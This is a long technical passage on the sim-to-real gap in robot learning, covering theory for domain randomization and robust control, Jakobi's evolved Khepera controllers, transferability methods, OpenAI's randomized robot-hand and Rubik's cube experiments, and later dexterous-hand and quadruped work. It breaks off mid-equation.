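The trace, tr(ΓF⁻¹), adds up the contributions of all the entries, while the robust bound multiplies the largest contribution by the number of entries. If one of 18 unknown entries contributes 1 and the others contribute 0.01 each, the trace is 1.17 and the robust bound is 18. The two are equal when all the entries contribute equally.

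Earlier work had proved that no method can achieve a better rate than tr(ΓF⁻¹)/N from such data, so certainty equivalence and domain randomization are both optimal up to a constant. That constant can matter, and in the domain randomization theorem it is at least 40. Robust control has only an upper bound, although it improves on an earlier one that fell as 1/√N. Fujinami and colleagues conjecture that robust control really does perform worse because it guards against the worst case, but they have no lower bound to prove it.

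The optimal rate also depends on shrinking the sampling distribution as data accumulate. The bound for domain randomization contains a term proportional to the distribution's variance, weighted by Γ. The ellipsoid's variance falls as 1/N, so this term falls with the rest. If the range is fixed, the term does not vanish. Judged by this bound alone, the best variance would be zero, which is certainty equivalence. Fujinami and colleagues choose the ellipsoid because it is about as wide as the distribution can be without worsening the rate, and they hope the width will help when data are scarce.

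The theory confirms that hope only for robust control. The burn-in for robust control depends on r, the radius of the region around the true system within which a controller designed for one well-chosen system stabilises all the others. In the one-dimensional example, a general theorem guarantees only r = 2 × 10⁻¹³, but a direct calculation gives 0.75. For domain randomization, the proven burn-in is worse than for certainty equivalence. Fujinami and colleagues conjecture that the true burn-in lies between those of the other two designs. A proof would have to rule out the possibility that, with a wide distribution, the controller has a very high cost near the true system and does well elsewhere. The same neglect of a small region produces the division by ν(ε) in the bound of Chen and colleagues.

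The burn-in conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and they are too conservative to be useful for planning experiments. In the one-dimensional example, κ is about 112, so κ⁴ is above 10⁸ and κ¹⁰ is above 10²⁰.

The numerical experiments agree with the conjectures. The first was repeated 500 times, with different random data each time, on a system with three state variables that is slightly unstable without control. Robust control and domain randomization both stabilised the system using data from fewer experiments than certainty equivalence. With more data, the excess cost of domain randomization fell faster than that of robust control and eventually matched the rate of certainty equivalence.

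The computed controllers only approximate the ones in the theory. For robust control, the program checked 30 points sampled from the ellipsoid instead of the whole set. For domain randomization, gradient descent started from the certainty-equivalent controller and left out, at each step, any sampled system that the current controller did not stabilise. Those systems have infinite cost, which would make the exact objective infinite too. This method has no proof of convergence, but Fujinami and colleagues report that it converges in their experiments if the steps are small enough.

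In a second experiment, a controller balances a simulated pendulum whose mass, length and gravity are unknown. It repeatedly plans a sequence of torques, either for the estimated pendulum alone or for the best average performance over 15 pendulums with parameters near the estimate. Over 100 repetitions, averaging performed better when data were scarce, and both versions then improved at the same rate. The experiment did not include a robust controller. The radius for sampling the 15 pendulums was a hand-set number divided by the number of recorded trajectories, so it shrank faster than a confidence region, which shrinks with the square root of the number of trajectories.

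In both experiments, the true system follows the same equations as the model and differs only in its parameters, so the designer can recover the true system with enough data. No choice of parameters makes a simulator's equations match a walking robot with flexible links and soft feet. Fujinami and colleagues consider robustness to this kind of error a key reason domain randomization succeeds in robotics, but they leave the theory of that robustness to future work.

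## Evolved robot controllers in the 1990s: how much noise to simulate

Roboticists were asking how much randomness a simulator should contain two decades before the term "domain randomization" came into use. In the early 1990s, some began to design controllers by artificial evolution. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate controllers, scores each on a task, and makes new candidates by recombining and randomly altering the better ones. This takes thousands of trials, which gave researchers a reason to use simulators. Rodney Brooks warned in 1992 that programs that worked on simulated robots would almost certainly fail on real ones, because real sensors and motors behave far less cleanly. Phil Husbands and Inman Harvey at the University of Sussex thought careful simulation could work. They proposed fitting the simulator to measurements and adding noise, perhaps more than the real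 robot has, to mask the remaining errors.

Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995), in *Noise and the reality gap*, tested these proposals on a robot. Their paper is the usual source of the term "reality gap", although the phrase appears only in the title. Schultz and colleagues had already studied simulator noise in 1990, but Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey compared several noise levels and ran the resulting controllers on hardware.

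### The Khepera experiment

The robot was a Khepera, a two-wheeled cylinder 5.8 centimetres across. Its eight infrared sensors detect nearby objects and can also measure ambient light. Jakobi and colleagues first wrote general equations for the wheels and sensors, leaving the constants open, and then took measurements on the real robot to fit them. For an infrared sensor, the simulator traces ten rays across 180 degrees and adds up

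cos θᵢ (a/dᵢ² + b),

where θᵢ is the angle of ray i and dᵢ the distance to whatever it hits. The fit gave a = 3515 and b = −91.4. For the wheels, the simulated motion matched the real motion best when the three constants of the simulated speed controller had the values the Khepera's own controller uses, which suggests that this part of the model was sound.

The controllers were small recurrent neural networks, typically with 10 to 12 neurons. In one task, the robot had to cover ground without hitting anything in a 50-centimetre square arena with four cylinders. The score was V(1 − √D), where V is the normalised sum of the wheel speeds and D is the absolute value of the summed difference between the left and right wheel speeds. Left and right turns cancel in D, so a robot that always turned the same way lost points. In the other task, the robot had to approach a desk lamp from the far end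 of a larger arena, and its score was one divided by the sum of its squared distances from the lamp.

For each task they ran evolution five times with no noise, five times with Gaussian noise of the measured size, and five times with double the measured standard deviation. They then marked each of the 30 resulting controllers out of 10, once for the quality of its behaviour in simulation and once for how closely the real robot's behaviour matched the simulated one. The averages were:

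| Noise in the simulator | Obstacles: quality | Obstacles: match | Light: quality | Light: match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 6.2 | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| As measured | 6.0 | 8.0 | 6.8 | 7.8 |
| Double | 4.8 | 6.8 | 5.8 | 5.4 |

Measured noise scored best in every column. The average match over both tasks was 7.9, against 5.9 without noise and 6.1 with double noise. With ten controllers in each group, differences this large are unlikely to be chance (a t-test on the published marks gives p-values of about 0.01 and 0.02). But the marks were subjective, and the authors, who gave them, don't mention hiding which noise level each controller came from.

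Neither mark measures how well the real robot did its task. One light-seeker got 10 for its match but only 5 for quality. This is a milder case of the robot that stands still and has no performance drop. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the performance drop than about the shortfall.

### How each kind of error hurt

Without noise, the simulated robot always reacts identically in the same situation. One controller evolved to avoid obstacles relied on this. It turned exactly ninety degrees at each wall and circled the arena forever, which scored well. Its network ignored the sensors on one side. The real Khepera never turned exactly ninety degrees, so it drifted off the circuit and hit objects on the side with the ignored sensors.

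The failure with double noise is less obvious. One light-seeking controller used a sensor on each side to drive the opposite wheel. When the robot faced the lamp, both sensors were too dimly lit to register reliably. In simulation, the extra noise occasionally pushed both inputs over the threshold at once, and the robot moved forward. The real sensors had too little noise for this, so the robot jittered on the spot and sometimes backed into the rear wall. The match between simulation and reality scored 2, the lowest of all 30.

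Some made-up numbers show how sharp this effect can be. Suppose each input sits one unit below its threshold, and the measured noise has a standard deviation of half a unit. One input crosses with probability 0.023, and both cross together with probability 0.0005. The network updates ten times a second, so the robot gets a push forward about once every three minutes. Doubling the noise raises the probability that both cross to 0.025, so the robot gets a push about every four seconds. A simulated trial lasted 20 seconds, so a strategy that is useless on the real robot could look quite good in simulation.

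Noise also affected which controllers evolution selected, because each score came from only two trials. Without noise, evolution favoured brittle strategies that did very well from some starting positions and very badly from others. With double noise, the same network could get very different scores in two identical tests. In either case, a controller with a lucky score could be selected over a better one, much like the simulation optimisation bias described earlier. Jakobi and colleagues considered it a coincidence that the same noise level gave both the best behaviour in simulation and the best match with reality.

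Transfer can also depend on whether sensors' errors are correlated. The simulator drew each sensor's noise independently, but Meeden (1998), in *Bridging The Gap Between Robot Simulations And Reality*, found that groups of certain types of sensors had shared errors. Transfer improved when she combined independent noise with shared noise. In the example above, if the two light sensors had identical errors, both inputs would cross the threshold with probability 0.023 even at the measured noise level, so getting the correlation wrong could matter about as much as doubling the noise.

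### Minimal simulations

Jakobi later concluded that the extra noise had failed because it was present in every trial, so controllers could evolve to depend on it. In the terms used here, independent noise at every step creates a single kernel, noisier than P*, and evolution adapts the controller to that kernel. Drawing a new noise level at the start of each trial would create a family of kernels, and a controller that depended on one particular level would do badly in many trials.

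Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis*, built a method on this distinction. The designer first chooses a base set, the interactions between robot and environment that are sufficient for the task, and models only these on reality. Everything else the simulator needs to run is an "implementation aspect". The designer randomizes these aspects so heavily from trial to trial that a controller's only practical strategy is to ignore them. The designer also varies the base set slightly between trials, by roughly as much as they think the model may be wrong. The simulator includes ordinary sensor noise at a realistic level. Jakobi hypothesized that a controller that consistently scores well across trials will transfer to the real robot, however crude the simulator. He called such simulators minimal simulations.

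Jakobi first tried this with a Khepera robot in a T-shaped maze. A light shone from one side as the robot came up the corridor, and at the junction it had to turn towards that side, so the controller needed memory. The simulator modelled only an endless straight corridor, using two small look-up tables and about 300 lines of code. When the simulated robot had gone far enough, the program moved it to a second corridor, turned ninety degrees to face the wall. The view ahead was now right, but behind the robot was a solid wall where the real maze has an opening. Jakobi therefore made the sensor readings from that stretch of wall high in some trials, low in others and random in the rest.

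The corridor's width (13 to 23 centimetres), its length, the robot's starting angle and the size of the lit section changed with each trial. To cover errors in the base set, he added a random offset of up to 1 centimetre per second to the wheel speeds and varied the range of the infrared sensors. Each score was an average over ten trials. The program also retested parents whenever they produced offspring, which made it harder for a controller to survive on one lucky score.

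An evolutionary run took about four hours and simulated 17 months of driving. One of the resulting networks then turned the right way in all 60 trials in the real maze. A third of those trials were in a corridor 11 centimetres wide, narrower than any in training.

The second, harder test used the Sussex gantry robot, a camera that hangs from a motorised frame and moves as if it were on wheels. It had to find a white triangle on a black wall and ignore a white square beside it. Earlier researchers had evolved controllers on the gantry itself over about 36 hours. Those controllers were roughly 80 per cent reliable in steady light but failed completely under lamps that flashed at different rates.

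Jakobi left the lamps out of the simulation and used only the fact that under nearly all conditions a pixel showing black wall reads between 0 and 13 and a pixel showing a white shape reads 14 or 15. In some trials the values within these ranges stayed constant, and in others they changed over time or as the robot turned. Pixels showing the floor or ceiling could take any value. He also varied the camera's angle, the positions of the shapes' corners and the robot's momentum, because the real mirror was warped and the real drive belts were loose. Under the flashing lights, the evolved controller reached the triangle in 195 of 200 runs. In three of the five failures it ran out of time, and in another Jakobi's body was blocking some of the light.

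Randomization made reliable controllers harder to evolve. Jakobi began with the type of network and the genetic algorithm from the earlier gantry work, but run after run produced no reliable controller, and he had to replace both. He had expected the method to have this limit. With too much variation, evolution produces no controller that works in every trial.

The two tests show that a very crude simulator can be enough for a real task, even one that depends on vision. They are weaker evidence about why it was enough. Jakobi did not report a comparison with the same simulators and fixed parameters. He had also changed the network and the algorithm, and those changes may also have contributed to the improvement over the earlier gantry controllers. His hypothesis is also hard to refute, since one can always blame a failure on an implementation aspect that the designer overlooked. He warned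 that such aspects can be hard to spot, and presented the hypothesis as a methodology to judge by its usefulness.

The choice of robot also matters. Jakobi and colleagues acknowledged that a Khepera is probably far easier to simulate accurately than many other robots. It is light enough that its momentum adds only a small modelling error, and a good run involves no collisions. Jakobi later reported successful transfer to a walking robot with sixteen motors, but he did not attempt anything like the grasping and fast running that later researchers took on.

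### From minimal simulations to domain randomization

Jakobi's procedure is effectively domain randomization, since it draws parameters at the start of each trial and selects controllers by their average score. *Domain Randomization and Generative Models for Robotic Grasping* (2017) traces the idea to him. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* considers it a key difference that recent methods change the simulator's parameters directly. That distinction holds for the 1995 experiment, which only added noise to sensors and motors, but not for Jakobi's 1997 work, which varied corridor widths, sensor constants and momentum. *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis* (2026) contrasts domain randomization with earlier methods that fixed their sample of parameters at the outset. Jakobi's procedure belongs with the modern methods by that criterion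 too, because it draws new parameters for each trial.

However, Jakobi wanted the randomness to produce controllers that behave the same way whatever the random values are, whereas the policies with memory in the previous section identify the simulator they are in and adapt to it. Ignoring the random values is right for an arbitrary feature such as the missing opening behind the robot. But friction and payload affect what the robot should do, so a controller that ignores them may perform worse than one that adapts.

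### Using a few real trials to steer the search

Sylvain Koos, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Stéphane Doncieux, working in Paris, tried to keep the search away from behaviours that the simulator predicts badly, rather than make controllers withstand the simulator's errors. Their central idea, described in *Crossing the Reality Gap* (Mouret, Koos and Doncieux, 2013), is a transferability function that takes a description of a candidate solution and returns a score for how well simulation and reality agree on it. The function isn't known in advance, so the algorithm estimates it by occasionally running a candidate on the real robot, measuring how far the result departs from the simulation, and fitting a regression model to these measurements. Evolution continues in the simulator with two objectives, a high simulated score and a high predicted transferability.

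It needs both objectives, as four imaginary gaits make clear:

| Gait | Distance in simulation | Distance in reality | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 cm | 30 cm | 70 cm |
| B | 70 cm | 65 cm | 5 cm |
| C (standing still) | 0 cm | 0 cm | 0 cm |
| D | 20 cm | 90 cm | 70 cm |

Selecting for simulated distance alone would give A, and selecting for agreement alone would give C. With two objectives, the algorithm discards a gait if another is at least as good on both and better on at least one. This leaves A, B and C, and the designer can then pick B.

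In their main paper on the method, also from 2013, Koos, Mouret and Doncieux tested it on navigation with an e-puck, a small wheeled robot, and on walking with a four-legged robot that had eight motorised joints. They report that about ten experiments on the physical robot were enough in both cases to find efficient controllers that transferred well. *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire* (2013) uses the approach to evolve a collection of walking gaits in one run. Oliveira, Doncieux and colleagues applied it to a small humanoid, the DARwIn-OP, in *Optimization of Humanoid Walking Controller*.

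In the averaged form of the simulation lemma, only errors in the states a policy visits count, which helps explain why so few trials can suffice. The transferability approach searches for policies that stay where the simulator is accurate, so the simulator doesn't have to be corrected elsewhere. But ten measurements are very few for a regression model, so the estimate can only be good if similar behaviours transfer similarly well.

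The method also discards gait D, the best of the four on the real robot, because the simulator underestimates its speed. Real trials don't prevent this, since the method penalizes D for the disagreement between simulation and reality, just as it penalizes A. Randomization might keep D if it did well in enough of the sampled simulators, but not if they all shared the error that makes it look slow.

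## OpenAI's robot hand: transfer from widely randomized simulation

Jakobi's tests did not show how much the randomization itself contributed to the transfer. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) used a robot arm that pushes a puck across a table to compare policies trained with and without randomization. All four researchers worked at OpenAI, which later applied the same approach to a five-fingered hand, a much harder machine to simulate.

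### Pushing a puck

The arm has seven joints and must slide a puck of about 200 grams to a randomly chosen spot. A trial succeeds if the puck ends up within 7 centimetres of it. The simulator has 95 random parameters, including these:

| Parameter | Range in training |
|---|---|
| Mass of each arm link | 0.25 to 4 times the default |
| Damping of each joint | 0.2 to 20 times the default |
| Puck mass | 0.1 to 0.4 kg |
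| Puck friction | 0.1 to 5 |
| Puck damping | 0.01 to 0.2 N·s/m |
| Table height | 73 to 77 cm |
| Gains of the joint controllers | 0.5 to 2 times the default |
| Average extra time per command | 1 to 8 ms on top of 40 ms |

Training draws these values at the start of each episode, but the extra time still varies around its average from step to step, and every sensor reading gets fresh noise. Some ranges are very wide. Joint damping, for example, varies by a factor of 100. Peng and colleagues did little to calibrate the simulator, and the real and simulated arms responded quite differently to the same commands.

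They tested four kinds of policy. One was recurrent, one received the last eight states and actions as extra input, and two had no memory, of which one trained without randomization. The published success rates correspond to these counts:

| Policy | Success in randomized simulation | Success on the real arm |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized, recurrent | 91% | 25 of 28 |
| Randomized, last eight steps as input | 87% | 14 of 20 |
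| Randomized, no memory | 83% | 8 of 12 |
| Not randomized, no memory | 51% | 0 of 10 |

The fair test of randomization compares the two policies without memory. The one trained with randomization succeeded 8 times out of 12 and the one trained without it 0 times out of 10, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.002). The evidence that memory helps is weaker. If memory had no effect, a difference as large as that between 25 of 28 with memory and 8 of 12 without it would still arise about one time in six.

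Peng and colleagues also trained recurrent policies with one kind of randomization switched off. Success fell to 14 of 22 trials with fixed link masses, 13 of 27 with fixed puck friction, 5 of 17 with a fixed time between commands, and 3 of 12 without sensor noise. Timing and sensing mattered at least as much as mass and friction. In a further test, they attached a packet of chips to the bottom of the puck, and the recurrent policy still succeeded 91 per cent of the time. The packet reduces friction, which they had varied fiftyfold in training, but the simulator did not model the packet's shifting contents.

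A robot arm can usually try again after a bad push, but a robot hand that drops its block cannot pick it up.

### What OpenAI calibrated and randomized

Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, used the Shadow Dexterous Hand, which has 24 joints and 20 motors that pull on tendons. A block lies on the palm, and the policy must turn it to within 0.4 radians (about 23 degrees) of a random target orientation, after which it gets a new target. The score is the number of targets reached in a row. A trial ends when the policy reaches 50 targets, the hand drops the block, or the policy spends more than 80 seconds on one target.

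The team first calibrated the simulator by recording a few minutes of finger movements on the real hand, replaying the same commands in simulation, and adjusting 264 parameters to bring the simulated joint angles close to the real ones. The simulator was still crude because it applied torque directly to the joints instead of through tendons and treated the fingertips as rigid.

They also withheld readings from sensors they could not simulate well. The hand's touch sensors measure the pressure of a fluid in each fingertip, which depends on temperature and air pressure as well as contact. The policy received only the positions of the fingertips and the block, not touch readings or joint angles. Motion-capture cameras supplied the fingertip positions, and the block's position came either from the same system or from a neural network using three ordinary cameras.

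They then randomized the physics around the calibrated values. Most of the ranges were much narrower than those for the puck: 0.95 to 1.05 times the calibrated value for the block's dimensions, 0.5 to 1.5 for masses, 0.7 to 1.3 for friction, 0.3 to 3 for joint damping, and 0.75 to 1.5 for motor gains. They also slightly varied the strength and direction of gravity.

Other additions imitated effects that the physics engine lacks:

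- In each episode, every motor has a one-in-two chance of responding one step late, which is 80 milliseconds.
- Each joint has some slack. When a command reverses direction, the joint responds weakly until the slack is taken up.
- Fingertip markers sometimes freeze for a second, as they do when the cameras lose track of them.
- Random forces push the block. They typically start at about a tenth of its weight and fade over several seconds.

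The random forces represent the model's other errors. Their frequency varies between episodes, from 0.1 to 10 per cent of steps, so a policy cannot learn to depend on one level of disturbance, as Jakobi's early controllers did.

Because most of the randomized parameters stay fixed for an episode, the policy is acting in a latent Markov decision process, and the team gave it a recurrent network so that it could adapt to each episode's parameters. Randomization increased the simulated experience needed to learn the task from about 3 years to about 100, and the training time from 1.5 hours to 50 on 6,144 processor cores and 8 graphics processors.

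### Removing the randomizations one group at a time

The full policy reached a median of 50 targets in simulation and 13 on the real hand. Leslie Kaelbling, a roboticist at MIT, told MIT Technology Review, in *A robot hand taught itself to solve a Rubik’s Cube*, that she would not have imagined it could be made to work. To find out what made the transfer possible, Andrychowicz and colleagues trained further policies without some of the randomizations or without memory, and ran each ten times on the hand:

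| Training | Median | Mean ± standard deviation | Individual trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| All randomizations | 13 | 18.8 ± 17.1 | 50, 41, 29, 27, 14, 12, 6, 4, 4, 1 |
| No sensor noise | 8.5 | 15.1 ± 14.5 | 45, 35, 23, 11, 9, 8, 7, 6, 6, 1 |
| No physics randomization | 2 | 3.5 ± 2.5 | 7, 7, 7, 3, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 1 |
| No imitation of unmodelled effects | 2 | 3.5 ± 4.8 | 16, 7, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0 |
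| No randomization | 0 | 1.1 ± 1.9 | 6, 2, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| All randomizations, policy without memory | 3.5 | 4.7 ± 4.1 | 15, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 3, 2, 2, 0 |

The same policy on the same hand scored anywhere from 1 to 50 in different trials. This is roughly the spread expected if each rotation had about a 5 per cent chance of ending the trial, so averages over ten trials are very imprecise. Even so, the physics randomization and the imitated effects each made a large enough difference to detect (a rank test on the individual trials gives p-values of about 0.02 and 0.01 respectively). The policy without any randomization was trained in the calibrated simulator, so its median of 0 is good evidence that calibration alone was not enough.

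Leaving out sensor noise made no clear difference with motion capture, which is very precise, but it lowered the median from 11.5 to 3.5 when the less precise camera system located the block.

The comparison of policies with and without memory has an extra weakness, because the team tested the policy without memory at a different time from the first five policies in the table. They alternated the trials of those five in case the hand changed during testing. Each row also represents a single trained policy, so the trials do not measure how much the results would vary between training runs.

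The results also depended on the movement and the object. Most drops happened while the wrist was tilting down, and a policy trained with that joint locked reached a median of 28.5 successful rotations in a row. Koos, Mouret and Doncieux's transferability approach similarly avoids behaviors that transfer poorly from simulation. The median was 5 with an eight-sided prism, and the hand never managed more than a few rotations in a row with a ball. The simulator did not vary any parameters for rolling, and a ball may also be more sensitive to small features of the hand, such as screw holes.

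### Automatic domain randomization

The 2018 policy trained without real data, but the engineers used the real hand to design its training. They spent months manually adjusting the randomization ranges and testing the resulting policies on the robot, much as one might tune the radius of an uncertainty set. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues replaced this manual tuning with an algorithm called automatic domain randomization.

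Every parameter has a range with a lower and an upper end, and at first both ends equal the calibrated value. The policy trains on simulators drawn from the current ranges. From time to time, the algorithm tests whether a range can grow:

1. It picks one parameter and one end of its range at random, sets the parameter to that end, draws the other parameters as usual, and runs the policy.
2. It stores the score with that end of the range. Once enough scores have accumulated, it averages them and clears the store.
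3. If the average is above an upper threshold, it moves that end outwards by a fixed step. If the average is below a lower threshold, it moves the end inwards. Otherwise the range stays as it is.

By the end of training for the block task, gravity ranged from 6 to 14 metres per second squared, the block's mass from 23 to 179 grams, and its width from 4.6 to 6.4 centimetres. Starting with a narrow range also speeds up learning. In simulation, policies trained on fixed ranges learned more slowly when the ranges were wider.

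With ordinary domain randomization, a policy can do badly in a small group of simulators as long as its average performance stays high. The boundary tests partly address this weakness, because a parameter's range stops growing when the policy does badly at its edge. But each test averages over all the other parameters, so the policy may still fail for some combinations, such as a heavy block with low friction.

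To measure the overall width, Akkaya and colleagues average the logarithms of the ranges' widths, so an increase of 0.69 means that the ranges have doubled on average. They compared policies on the block task with 500 simulated and 10 real trials each. All the simulated scores come from the same hand-designed ranges, similar to those of 2018:

| Policy | Average log-width | Mean in simulation | Mean on the hand ± standard error | Median on the hand |
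|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 policy, tested in 2018 | – | 43.4 | 18.8 ± 5.4 | 13 |
| 2018 policy, tested again in 2019 | – | 33.8 | 4.0 ± 1.7 | 2 |
| New policy, 2018 ranges | −0.348 at most | 42.5 | 2.7 ± 1.1 | 1 |
| Automatic ranges, same training time | 0.126 | 40.5 | 13.3 ± 3.6 | 11.5 |
| Automatic ranges, much longer training | 0.393 | 46.7 | 32.0 ± 6.4 | 42 |

The third and fourth rows give the cleanest comparison because those two policies had the same network, settings and training time. The policy with automatic ranges, which were at least 1.6 times as wide on average, scored slightly lower in simulation but about five times as high on the real hand. The last policy did better still, but it had more computing power and much more training, so its advantage may not come from wider ranges alone.

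The table also shows the shortfall separately from the performance drop. In 2019, the 2018 policy reached 4 targets on average, while the best new policy reached 32 on essentially the same hand. The old policy's shortfall was therefore at least about 28 targets, allowing for sampling error.

Randomization mattered even more for vision. A network trained on rendered images without randomization misjudged the cube's orientation by about 4 degrees in simulation and by 129 degrees on real images, which is no better than random guessing (about 126 degrees on average). With randomized lighting, colours and camera positions, the errors were 6.5 degrees in simulation and 7.8 on real images.

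### The Rubik's cube

A Rubik's cube is harder to simulate than a block because its 26 outer pieces press against each other and can jam. The simulated cube has 66 degrees of freedom, and the team calibrated it only roughly and relied on randomization to cover the remaining error. A standard program computed the solution, and the policy carried out the moves by turning the top face or flipping the whole cube to bring another face to the top.

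In each test the hand started with a solved cube and scrambled it, which takes the same movements as solving it. All trials used the same randomly generated scramble of 26 quarter turns and 17 flips. Nearly every cube position can be solved in fewer than 26 quarter turns. Half of the scramble, 22 moves including 15 quarter turns, served as an easier test.

| Policy | Source of the face angles | Mean moves ± standard error | Half the scramble | Full scramble |
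|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 ranges, two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 1.8 ± 0.4 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Automatic ranges, two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 3.8 ± 1.0 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Automatic ranges, months of training | Sensors in the cube | 26.8 ± 4.9 | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| The same policy | Cameras | 12.8 ± 3.4 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Two successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate between 3 and 56 per cent. The observed rate is low partly because the task is long. A hand that completes each move with probability 0.96 will finish 43 moves in a row only 17 per cent of the time.

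The best results also required a modified cube with sensors inside. With cameras alone, the hand never completed the full scramble, even though the team had cut a corner out of each centre sticker so the vision network could tell how far a face had turned.

The team also disturbed the real hand while it worked. They put a rubber glove on it, tied fingers together, covered the hand and the cube with a blanket, and poked them with a pen and a toy giraffe. None of these disturbances appeared in training. According to OpenAI's announcement, the hand still managed most flips and rotations under every disturbance, though less well than usual. Nobody counted the failures, so the tests don't show how much performance fell.

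### Does the policy adapt during a trial?

OpenAI argued that training on so many simulators forces the policy to learn about the one it is in, because the network is too small to memorise a separate solution for each. The best evidence for this comes from 10,000 simulated trials of the cube task by Akkaya and colleagues. The policy's first flip took about 1.6 seconds longer than later flips, which took about 4 seconds. When they erased the network's memory after the tenth flip, the next flip took longer again, and the policy then recovered. Redrawing the physical parameters had a similar effect and also caused more failures. When they disabled a random joint, failures rose sharply and then declined, but the policy never did as well as with an intact hand.

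The test with erased memory is the most informative because it removes only what the policy has learned about the physics and leaves the physics unchanged. The delay after the erasure was much smaller than the delay at the start of a trial. Much of the initial slowness therefore probably comes from the cube's random, often awkward starting position rather than from the time the policy needs to learn the physics.

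The team also tested whether the policy's memory held information about the cube's physical properties. They trained a second, small network to predict from that memory whether the simulated cube was larger or smaller than average. Its accuracy was close to chance at the start of a trial and rose above 80 per cent within seconds. Accuracy for the cube's mass reached only 50 to 60 per cent, perhaps because mass matters less when turning the faces.

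The hardware evidence for adaptation comes mainly from comparing policies with and without memory. Andrychowicz and colleagues noticed that policies without memory often got stuck until time ran out. Memory brought no benefit in simulation without randomization, which suggests that it helps with unknown physics rather than with the task in general. These results fit adaptation well, but no experiment measured whether the real hand became faster or more reliable during a trial. The team had the impression that the hand dropped the cube more often early on, but did not test this.

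### What the transfer cost

The strongest evidence against broad robustness is the second test of the 2018 policy. Since the first test, the team had extended the rubber on the fingertips, enlarged a pulley in the wrist, replaced the tendon tensioners and changed the motors' torque limits. The policy's median score on the hand fell from 13 to 2. Akkaya and colleagues attribute the drop to changes in both the hardware and the simulator, but a new simulator cannot affect how an already trained policy performs on a real hand. Training with random delays and forces, and with friction up to 30 per cent above or below the calibrated value, apparently did not make the policy robust to these changes in the hand it was designed for.

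Automatic domain randomization produced policies that worked on the modified hand, but it did not replace modelling. In the old model, the two end joints of a finger bent by similar amounts, whereas in the real finger the inner joint bends first. The team therefore added tendons and pulleys to the simulated fingers. They then calibrated the new model, and report that both changes improved performance significantly. Randomization started from the calibrated values, so both methods contributed to the policies' success.

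Training for the cube ran for several months on 64 graphics processors and 920 machines with 32 processor cores each, and used about 13,000 years of simulated experience. Irpan (2019), in a blog post about the project, notes that OpenAI had solved the cube in simulation after two months. Getting a real hand to turn a block took another year, and solving the cube with a real hand took a further 14 months.

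### Dexterous hands in 2025 and 2026

The equipment has become simpler since then. *Visual Dexterity* (Chen, Tippur and colleagues, 2022) trained a controller in simulation that uses a single depth camera to turn objects of unfamiliar shapes to any orientation. It works even with the palm facing down, where the fingers must hold the object against gravity. The median reorientation took about seven seconds.

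*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of 113 papers, describes the training procedure that has become usual. A teacher policy first learns in a simulator that runs thousands of copies at once on a graphics processor, where the teacher is given exact positions and physical parameters. A student policy then learns to imitate the teacher using only camera images and joint angles, and this student policy controls the robot. Researchers still expect a new method to be tested on turning a cube in the hand. A rival approach trains without a simulator, using demonstrations by people who control the hand remotely.

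According to another survey, *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), reinforcement learning in simulation is still the main method for reorienting objects in the hand, a skill that is hard to demonstrate. Policies trained this way now twist the lids off unfamiliar bottles with two hands. For spinning a pen, researchers train a policy first on simulated motions and then on fewer than 50 real ones. A system called DrEureka uses a language model to choose the randomization ranges, and its choices work as well as those of human designers.

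Testing has become more careful too. *DexSim2Real* (2026) reports 50 real trials for each task, repeated with three random seeds and judged by two people who did not know which method they were watching. Every method that trained in simulation had the same 48 hours on one graphics processor, or the equivalent. But the paper's test of in-hand rotation is a single quarter turn of a cube, a much shorter task than OpenAI's.

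Robot hands are still unreliable at longer sequences of actions. In *HANDFUL* (2026), a robot hand had to grasp a block and then perform a second action, using motions retrieved from successful simulated runs. It did both in 10 of 15 trials when the second action was pushing an object, 8 for pressing a button, 6 each for twisting a knob and pulling a drawer, and 4 for picking up a second object. Most failures happened during the second action.

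Sim-to-real training has spread much less in manipulation than in walking. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) reports widespread industrial use of four-legged and humanoid robots trained this way, while most robots that handle objects still have simple two-fingered grippers. It attributes this difference to the difficulty of modelling touch sensors and motors. OpenAI avoided having to model touch sensors in 2018 by giving the policy no touch readings, but a robot that must control how hard it grips needs information about force. According to *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era*, the first policy to transfer that skill without further training on the real hand relied on a fast simulation of touch and measurements of how much torque the motors produce for a given current.

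## Four-legged robots: randomizing the dynamics or measuring the motors

OpenAI's robot hand needed randomization even after the engineers had calibrated the simulator. Experiments on four-legged robots gave more mixed evidence for randomization. On two robots, it could not make up for a poor model of the motors, and a third walked after training without randomized dynamics.

The motor model matters so much because in all four experiments below, the policy does not command torques directly. It sets target angles, many times a second, and a simple controller turns each one into a torque:

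torque = k_p (target − q) − k_d q̇

Here q is the joint's angle and q̇ its speed. The gain k_p acts like a spring that pulls the joint towards the target, and k_d acts like a damper. This is a proportional-derivative (PD) controller. If the simulator models the motor's response to the command incorrectly, the error affects every joint at every step.

### Minitaur: fixing the motors first

In *Sim-to-Real*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2018) trained gaits for the Minitaur, a small robot with eight motors. With the physics engine's default settings, the policy learned a slow walk in simulation, but the real robot fell immediately.

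They traced the failure to two errors in the kernel. The first was the motor model. The physics engine chose each motor's force so that the joint would satisfy the control equation at the end of the time step, whereas a real controller can only react to the current angle. With high gains, a motor could therefore be stable in simulation and oscillate in reality. Tan and colleagues replaced this with the standard equations of an electric motor,

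current = (V − K q̇)/R, torque = K × current,

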